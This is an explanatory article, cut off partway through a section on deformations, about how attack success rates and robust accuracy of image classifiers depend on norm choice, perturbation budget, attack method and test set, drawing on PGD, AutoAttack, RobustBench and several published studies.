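# Evaluating adversarial robustness: how attack success rates depend on norm bounds, perturbation type and test subsets

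## What does an attack success rate measure?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture with small, deliberate changes that make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers who test classifiers with such changes usually report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attacked images for which they found a change that worked. The same classifier can have a rate of 20% or 90%, depending on how they set up the test.

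The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper describes changes too faint for a person to notice that made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise has no comparable effect. Handwritten digits were still classified correctly about half the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the network under attack to zero. Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

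### Scores, sizes and what the attacker knows

For each picture the network computes one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, and the label with the highest logit is the network's answer. A formula named softmax turns them into confidences that add up to one:

confidence in label i = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all labels j)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" give confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the confidence in "cat" to almost 100% but doesn't change the network's answer on any picture. So confidence depends partly on the scale of the logits.

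An additive perturbation adds a small positive or negative number to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, but many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which is why size limits are often written as fractions like 8/255. Researchers measure a perturbation's size with one of four ℓp norms. For example, the perturbation (3, 0, −4) to a grey picture of three pixels adds 3 to the first pixel, leaves the second unchanged and subtracts 4 from the third. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 4. Its ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7, and its ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm, despite the name) is the number of changed entries, 2. The perturbation (0, 0, −5) is larger than the first by ℓ∞, smaller by ℓ1 and ℓ0, and the same size by ℓ2. An ℓ∞ limit of 4 would therefore allow the first perturbation but not the second.

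The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows. In a white-box test the attacker has the whole network, including its internal numbers. In a black-box test the attacker has less, perhaps only the ability to submit pictures and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption because of the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, and because a network that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less. A network that withstands attackers with less knowledge can still fail against a white-box attack, often badly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues attacked a defended network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Their white-box attack cut its accuracy to 50.0%.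 When they prepared the same attack on an independently trained copy and used the resulting pictures on the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. With an ordinary, undefended copy as the source, accuracy was 86.0%, just below the 87.3% on unaltered pictures.

### How an attack searches

That white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which has been the field's workhorse ever since. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label; for the cat above it is 0.17. Because the attacker has the network, they can compute the gradient of this loss, that is, for every pixel, whether brightening it a little would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and a step size of 2 (the settings Mądry and colleagues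 used on CIFAR-10), the attack on three pixels goes like this:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget, say (5, −3, 0).
2. Compute the gradient at that point and keep only its signs, say (+, −, +).
3. Move each pixel one step in the direction of its sign, which gives (7, −5, 2).
4. Project. Pull any change beyond 8 back to 8, and any pixel value outside the valid range back inside it. Here there is nothing to do, but a second step with the same signs would give (9, −7, 4), and projection turns that into (8, −7, 4).
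5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then check whether the label has changed. If it has not, the attacker can start again from another random point.

In symbols, one round is

x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

where α is the step size, L the loss and Π the projection. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It is descent on the negative loss.) The older fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step of the full budget and stops.

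Taking more steps lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD's own adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On handwritten digits, using twenty random starts instead of one lowered another network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

PGD maximizes a loss that is only a stand-in for the attacker's goal, a wrong answer, and taking more steps doesn't fix this. Suppose one perturbation moves the cat's logits to 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The loss rises to 1.00, but the answer is still "cat". Another perturbation moves them to 2.5, 2.6 and 1.0. The loss rises only to 0.85, but the answer changes to "dog". An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

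PGD is what *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls a fixed-budget attack. The evaluator sets a limit on the perturbation's size, and the attacker tries to cause an error within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, however large that is. Szegedy and colleagues' original search was a minimum-norm attack. They looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network give x + r a label of the attacker's choosing, while every pixel stays in its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label, and searched for the weight at which the label just flipped.

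At any one budget, a perfect fixed-budget attack and a perfect minimum-norm attack would give the same information, because the fixed-budget attack succeeds exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is within the budget. However, the minimum-norm result covers every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new one.

### From distances to percentages

Suppose a classifier correctly labels eight of the ten images in a test set. For those eight, a perfect minimum-norm attack finds smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Each number is its image's input margin, the distance to the nearest change of label. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeds on the five images with margins of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so its success rate is five out of eight, or 62.5%.

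Three quantities describe this outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, here 80%. The attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right both before and under attack, here three in ten, or 30%. The two images it got wrong from the start lower robust accuracy at every budget, since the attacker doesn't need to change them.

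A short derivation links the three. Let there be N images, of which the classifier gets C right and the attack then breaks B. Robust accuracy is (C − B)/N, and taking out the factor C/N gives C/N × (1 − B/C). In words:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on correctly classified images)

For the ten images that is 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.3. Other budgets give other pairs:

| ℓ∞ budget | Images broken | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
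|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 30% |
| 20/255 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the classifier's robustness curve. The identity holds only when the success rate's denominator is the number of correctly classified images. Cinà and colleagues divide by the size of the whole dataset, which would raise the success rate from 62.5% to 70%.

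### Why a real attack gives only an upper bound

The ten-image example assumed a perfect attack, but real attacks can miss harmful perturbations. A successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable, since anyone can check the altered picture, but a failed one may mean either that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or that the search missed it. If the attack had failed on the image at distance 7, the evaluator would have reported a success rate of 50% and a robust accuracy of 40%, ten points above the true value. Measured robust accuracy on a given set of images is therefore always at least as high as the true value. Computing the true value is infeasible for networks of any useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even when the network has a single layer.

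*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tests attacks that may change only a few pixels, by any amount. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, with 20 pixels to change, it reports a robust accuracy of 34.8% under its own attack and 35.2% under a rival. The two attacks broke partly different images, so these similar figures don't show that either attack found nearly every image that could be broken. Of the 2,000 test images, the new attack broke 66 that the rival missed, and the rival broke 58 that the new one missed. Counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds lowers robust accuracy to 31.9%, and the true figure may be lower still.

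Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which the verifier has such a proof, and accuracy under attack can never fall below it. The two bounds nearly meet for one 2020 network on the public leaderboard RobustBench, which has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, leaving only about 40 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images in doubt. However, its clean accuracy is 44.73%, so it misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. For most networks, certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack, and evaluators rely on attacks.

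### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, so it matters who chooses and tunes the attack. For years, the people who proposed a defence also chose and tuned the attacks used to test it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced this practice with AutoAttack, a fixed package that leaves the user nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which all the earlier attacks failed.

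The first attack in AutoAttack is a version of PGD on cross-entropy that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them at set checkpoints when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. The second attack uses the same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this loss divides the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, but it can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy to zero and stall the search. AutoAttack uses a variant of the ratio that targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, and it counts as a success if the perturbation it finds fits the budget. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no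 gradients and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They recommended it as the minimal test for a new defence and did not call it the strongest possible attack, a distinction that later users have sometimes ignored.

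A small run shows the bookkeeping. In the guide to their software package, also named *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack a 2019 network on 50 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network gets 46 right, a clean accuracy of 92%. The cross-entropy attack breaks 19 of the 46, which leaves 27 images, or 54%. The second loss breaks one more, and robust accuracy ends at 52%. In the terms of the identity, the success rate is 20/46, about 43.5%, and 0.92 × (1 − 0.435) = 0.52. A plain PGD attack on the same 50 images had given 58%. (Fifty images are far too few for a stable estimate; on the leaderboard the same network has 59.53%.)

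RobustBench applies AutoAttack to networks from many papers under common rules. On CIFAR-10 the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and on ImageNet the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The maintainers exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because these features tend to make standard attacks fail without making the network any safer. They also accept results from outside attacks, and a separate column, "best known robust accuracy", shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

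In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table held 98 defended networks and, for comparison, one undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. First place went to a very large network from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so AutoAttack succeeds on 21.3% of the images it classifies correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. Progress since 2017 has been large. The network of Mądry and colleagues is listed at 44.04% robust accuracy, slightly below the 45.8% they had measured with twenty steps of PGD. Accuracies are much lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the first entry there has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the average robust accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 53.44%. It also reports that none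 of them dates from after 2024, so more robust networks may exist that are not on the list.

The second-placed entry shows why the extra column exists. It is the first-placed network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowered its score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and so names this entry the most robust model.

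The leaderboard also shows that a success rate can be misleading without the clean accuracy. The 2019 network from the 50-image run has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy on the full test set, which implies a success rate of 33.6%. For the network with the mathematical proofs, the figures are 44.73% and 32.64%, which imply a success rate of 27.0%. The second network has the lower success rate even though it classifies little more than half as many images correctly under attack.

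An attack success rate depends on five choices: the allowed changes, the size limit, the search method, the inputs and the test for success. In the ten-image example, the attacker could only add a perturbation to the pixel values, and the eight distances don't predict what would happen if the attacker could rotate the images instead. The size limit was 8/255, and halving it lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 37.5%. The search was perfect, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The inputs were all eight correctly classified images, and attacking only the five with the largest margins would have given a rate of 40%. Any wrong label counted as a success. Requiring one particular wrong label would take a perturbation at least as large on every image, so the rate could not rise above 62.5%.

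## How do the norm and the size limit change the result?

The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 12 in the ℓ1 norm, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They look like one limit in three different units, but they allow very different changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

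√(3,072 × (8/255)²) ≈ 1.74

This is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Yet the ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Four simple perturbations are enough to compare all three limits:

| Change to the picture | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Within which limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | ℓ∞ only |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 24.1 | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
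| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |

Each limit allows some perturbations that each of the others forbids, so none of them is simply the strictest. A success rate at one limit puts no bound, in either direction, on the success rate at another. (Deformations, which move image content, need size limits of their own.)

There is a general relation between the norms, which Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, use to compare them. For any perturbation of d values,

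ℓ∞ norm ≤ ℓ2 norm ≤ ℓ1 norm ≤ √d × ℓ2 norm ≤ d × ℓ∞ norm

Conversions based on this relation are valid but too weak to be very useful. If a network withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255, it is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to the same size, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation on one value. The gap between the two norms grows with picture size. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, a common input size for ImageNet networks, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1.

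Even passing two of the tests does not imply passing the third. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, consider a network that withstands everything within the ℓ1 limit and everything within the ℓ∞ limit. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation outside both limits has the norm

√( ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

where ε∞ and ε1 are the two limits. For CIFAR-10 this is about 0.22, less than half the usual ℓ2 limit. The attacker changes one value by slightly more than 8/255 and the other 3,071 values by about 1/255 each, which brings the total just above 12.

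The guarantee is better for a linear classifier, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If such a classifier gives two pictures the same label, it also gives that label to every mixture of them. Mixtures of harmless ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations are therefore harmless, and Croce and Hein's formula for this case gives a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of about 0.61. Croce and Hein conjecture that something similar holds approximately for neural networks.

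### Sparse and dense perturbations

The norm also determines the shape of the strongest perturbation. Suppose a picture has three values and the gradient of the loss is (6, −3, 2), so that raising the first value slightly raises the loss by six times as much. If the loss keeps changing at these rates, the best perturbations of size 1 are:

- in the ℓ∞ norm, (1, −1, 1), which changes every value by the full limit and raises the loss by 11;
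- in the ℓ2 norm, (6/7, −3/7, 2/7), which is proportional to the gradient and raises the loss by 7;
- in the ℓ1 norm, (1, 0, 0), which puts everything on the most sensitive value and raises the loss by 6.

ℓ∞ attacks therefore tend to be dense, with small changes everywhere, while ℓ1 attacks tend to be sparse, with large changes in a few places. Pixel values have a fixed range, though, and this makes ℓ1 attacks less sparse than the example suggests. A value of 0.7 can rise by only 0.3, so the attacker has to spend the rest of the budget elsewhere. For pictures with random pixel values, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, calculate that the best ℓ1 step with a budget of 12 changes more than 24 values on average. Earlier versions of PGD for the ℓ1 norm handled the pixel range only approximately and never reached some of the allowed perturbations. As a result, papers that relied on them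 had overestimated ℓ1 robustness.

ℓ0 attacks, which may change a few entries by any amount, are close relatives of ℓ1 attacks. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) proves this for a picture whose values all lie in the middle of their range. If one takes all the perturbations that an ℓ0 limit allows and adds every mixture of them, the result is exactly an ℓ1 limit combined with the pixel range. Against a linear classifier, ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks with these matching limits are equally strong.

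A network trained to resist dense perturbations may have little resistance to sparse ones. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations only. Its clean accuracy was 83.7%, and its robust accuracy was 48.1% at the ℓ∞ limit, 59.8% at the ℓ2 limit and 7.7% at the ℓ1 limit. The corresponding attack success rates were 43%, 29% and 91%, respectively.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such a conflict between norms is unavoidable in one artificial task. Each input in this task has the label +1 or −1 and contains one strong value, which usually equals the label, and many weak values, which are mostly noise. In an example with 10,000 weak values, each has an average of 0.02 for the label +1 and −0.02 for −1, and a standard deviation of 1. For an input labelled +1, their sum averages 200 with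 a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can move it by 400, which makes the classifier wrong 97.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong value resists this ℓ∞ attacker, but the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong value from +1 to −1. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that every possible classifier for the task has an error rate of at least 50%, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

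The conflict is much milder on real images. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, networks trained on several kinds of perturbation usually made 5 to 10% more errors than those trained on one kind. Croce and Hein trained their ℓ∞ network for three more passes through the data, using both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%, while its ℓ1 robust accuracy rose from 7.7% to 48.7%. Its ℓ2 robust accuracy also rose, from 59.8% to 68.1%, although the extra training included no ℓ2 attacks. Most of the network's weakness to ℓ1 attacks therefore came from its original training rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

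Evaluators sometimes try to make norms comparable by choosing size limits that reduce accuracy equally. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, did this for norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2 on nine network designs and four datasets. For each norm, they chose the size limit at which accuracy fell to a third of its clean value, then compared the shapes of the perturbations. Perturbations generally became smoother and less sparse towards ℓ2. After adversarial training, attacks with norms close to ℓ1 had to change a larger share of the pixels, and on some networks almost the whole image. Because this method fixes the attack success rate at two thirds for every norm, it suits the study of perturbation shapes but can't show which norm is more dangerous for a network.

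### The robustness curve

Even with the norm settled, the evaluator has to choose a budget, and a robustness curve shows the result for all budgets at once. Göpfert and colleagues define it through the probability of error under attack. For a classifier f, a random picture x with correct label y, and a budget ε, let

E(ε) = probability that some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y

Robust accuracy is then R(ε) = 1 − E(ε). On a test set, R(ε) is the share of images with an input margin greater than ε, where images the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation are assigned a margin of zero. R(ε) equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never increases as ε grows.

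Comparing two classifiers at a single budget can mislead because their curves can cross. Compare the ten-image classifier from the previous section with a new one that has a margin of exactly 6/255 on each of its eight correctly classified images. At a budget of 4/255, the old classifier has 50% robust accuracy and the new one has 80%. At 8/255, the old classifier still has 30% and the new one has 0%.

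Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings among five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same design but different training. Their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
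| Training on a provable loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin enlargement with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin enlargement for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best network at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but the worst of the four defended networks at 8/255. All of these networks are weak by today's standards, but rankings can change with the budget even when networks are not weak. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of budgets with no budgets in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second. They also found that 12 of the 22 conference papers they reviewed from 2019 and 2020 reported robustness at only one budget.

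Relying on one budget can also distort training. A method can give many images a margin just above the official budget, which improves the reported score without protecting against slightly larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this on two datasets of small greyscale images, where the curves bent close to the budget used in training.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, had already recommended curves as the main way to report results, after running 15 attacks on 16 networks. They compared PGD-based adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES did better at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but worse at 0.15 (about 38/255). They also plotted curves against the number of attack steps or queries, and the ranking of networks changed along those curves too.

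A robustness curve still depends on the choice of norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. A neural network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is curved, so changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. In one of their examples, every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabolic boundary, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances vary from point to point. The ℓ2 curve therefore drops from 100% to zero at a single budget, while the other two fall in steps.

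### Thirty networks under four norms

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured robustness curves for 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For each network and norm, they ran a set of minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation found for each image.

Running all the attacks in full would take a great deal of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles with a fixed number of queries. A query is one pass through the network, either forwards to get an answer or backwards to get a gradient. The procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack run that gives the largest improvement per query, as measured by the optimality score from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. The larger ensembles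 extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13, where they worked almost as well.

They then compared the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack at the standard budgets. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, which leaves 90 combinations of network and norm. The new ensembles found at least as many harmful perturbations in 62 of them: 29 of the 30 networks in the ℓ2 norm, 20 in the ℓ1 norm and 13 in the ℓ∞ norm. For one ImageNet network, labelled I3, ℓ2 robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points over the 13 networks used for checking. It also used fewer queries, between 183 and 7,566 depending on the network and norm, because it skips images that it has already broken.

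The ensembles look better when compared over whole robustness curves, matching or beating AutoAttack on all 13 of these networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison is less direct because AutoAttack gives only one point per run. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines, which makes AutoAttack look a little weaker than it is wherever the actual curve dips below a line.

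The budget strongly affected the rankings. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by AutoAttack at ten different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ norm. However, rank changes can exaggerate the differences between networks. At the standard ℓ2 budget, five CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, a spread of 16 images out of 1,000, so a difference of a few images can move a network several places.

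Some of the reversals are too large to be explained by a few images. The CIFAR-10 network C19 was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and C9 was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 has 71.1% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%, but C9 is ahead at larger budgets. In the ℓ∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair whose order reverses beyond the standard budget, the ImageNet networks I3 and I1. Their robust accuracies at 4/255 are 53.9% and 45.2%. Most of the ℓ∞ rank changes therefore probably happen at smaller budgets, where differences in clean accuracy still matter a lot.

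Changing the norm has an even greater effect than changing the budget. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets:

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
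| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

C6 leads C8 by 31 points in the ℓ∞ norm but trails it by 43 points in ℓ1, and the two are almost level in ℓ2. C10 and C11 are more directly comparable because they come from the same paper and both use ResNet-18. C10 leads by 13.5 points in ℓ∞ but trails by 37.8 in ℓ1. Training on several norms did not guarantee good results in every norm, since C11 beats C9 in all three columns. On ImageNet, rankings vary less between norms, and three networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks rank among the top four in every norm on Scionis and colleagues' measure of overall robustness.

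Well before this, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) had reported in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* that which network was more vulnerable could depend on whether the attack was sparse or dense. They attacked two undefended networks, ResNet and CapsNet, on 100 CIFAR-10 images with two black-box search methods. Using the more successful method in each case, changing ten pixels succeeded on 85% of images for ResNet and 57% for CapsNet, while changing every value by up to 10/255 succeeded on 83% for ResNet and 97% for CapsNet.

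### Ranking networks without a budget

Scionis and colleagues propose to rank networks by their whole curves with a score named the Defense Optimality Index. The calculation, for one norm, goes as follows:

1. For each image and each network, record the smallest harmful perturbation that the attacks found.
2. For each image, keep the largest of these sizes over all the networks. Together they describe an imaginary network, the "defense frontier", which is as robust on every image as the best real network is on that image.
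3. Compute the area under the frontier's robustness curve, up to the budget at which it reaches zero.
4. Divide the area under a real network's curve by the frontier's area.

A network with an index of 100% would match the frontier at every budget. The best CIFAR-10 networks reach 72.2% in the ℓ0 norm, 81.9% in ℓ1, 82.0% in ℓ2 and 87.7% in ℓ∞, and a different network ranks first in each norm. C16, the network with almost no robustness in the table above, ranks first in ℓ0. C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ but only 13th, 14th and 16th of 20 in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

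The area has a simple meaning. An image contributes a height of 1/N to the curve until the budget reaches its margin, so it adds its margin divided by N to the area. The whole area is therefore the average margin, with zeros for misclassified images, and

Defense Optimality Index = network's average margin / frontier's average margin

Suppose network A has margins of 2, 4 and 12 on three images, and network B has margins of 6, 6 and 3. Their averages are 6 and 5. The frontier takes the larger margin on each image (6, 6 and 12), which gives an average of 8, so A scores 75% on the index and B scores 62.5%. A scores higher because of its very large margin on the third image. With a size limit of 5, B withstands the attack on two of the three images and A on only one.

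Instead of using a single budget, the index gives equal weight to every part of the range, so a gain far beyond any realistic budget counts as much as the same gain at a small one. In the ℓ2 norm, for example, C9 has a higher index than C19 (60.4% against 59.5%), although it trails C19 by 12 points at the standard budget. An evaluator who cares about perturbations of size 0.5 would choose the wrong network by following the index. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show where along the curve a network is strong, and they advise users to also consider which part matters for them.

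The area under a robustness curve also depends on clean accuracy, which is where the curve starts. Cinà and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between models with different clean accuracy unfair. The dependence is useful for choosing a network to deploy, since misclassified images should count against it, but not for studying how far correctly classified images lie from the decision boundary.

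The pool of networks has a more limited effect on the scores. If A's largest margin in the example were 18 instead of 12, the frontier's average would rise to 10 and B's score would drop from 62.5% to 50%, with no change in B. An index of 60% is therefore meaningful only with a list of the networks compared. But adding a network to the pool can't reverse the order of two others, because all networks in one norm share the same denominator. Stronger attacks can reverse it, because they may shrink one network's margins more than another's. The pool of attacks contains only white-box methods that follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that it doesn't give faithful results for defences that hide their gradients.

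A comparison sometimes needs no budget or weights, because one curve lies below the other throughout. C9's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 queries is below C6's after 12,000, and further attacks on C9 could only lower its curve more. Scionis and colleagues conclude that an evaluator could reject C9 at that point and save the remaining 8,000 queries. This is a sensible practical rule, but it doesn't prove that C6 is more robust, since a better attack might still lower C6's curve too.

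### When a fixed budget makes sense

A fixed budget is the better choice when the threat has a known limit. For example, a service might compare each uploaded picture with a stored original and reject it if any value differs by more than 4/255. Anyone attacking the classifier behind this check has an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so the network's behavior at 12/255 is irrelevant. Averaging over the whole curve would obscure the result at 4/255.

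Most benchmarks do not model such an attacker. The budgets on RobustBench come from earlier papers, and Croce and colleagues justify them by arguing that perturbations within them should not change a picture's true label. They call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A common budget still has practical advantages. It matches the budget the networks were trained for and lets many groups compare their results directly. Because it is set in advance, nobody can pick the budget at which their own network outperforms the others.

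Because a perturbation must not change the true label, a sensible budget also depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between pictures with different labels. The smallest distance they found was 0.88 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A picture halfway between two pictures with different labels is within half the distance of both. A classifier can give it only one label, so with a budget of half the distance, the classifier must fail on at least one of the two originals. This happens at about 34/255 for the closest pair in CIFAR-10, far above the usual limit of 8/255, and at about 9/255 for the closest pair of traffic signs.

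## What is an adversarial deformation, and how is one found?

A deformation moves parts of an image slightly instead of adding numbers to its pixel values. It is adversarial if an attacker has chosen it so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Gauksson introduced the idea in a master's thesis, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017). *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) and *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) then each presented an attack.

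To deform a picture, the attacker picks a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. Together these make up the displacement field. The pixel in column u and row v takes its new value from a displaced position in the original picture:

new(u, v) = old(u + Δu, v + Δv)

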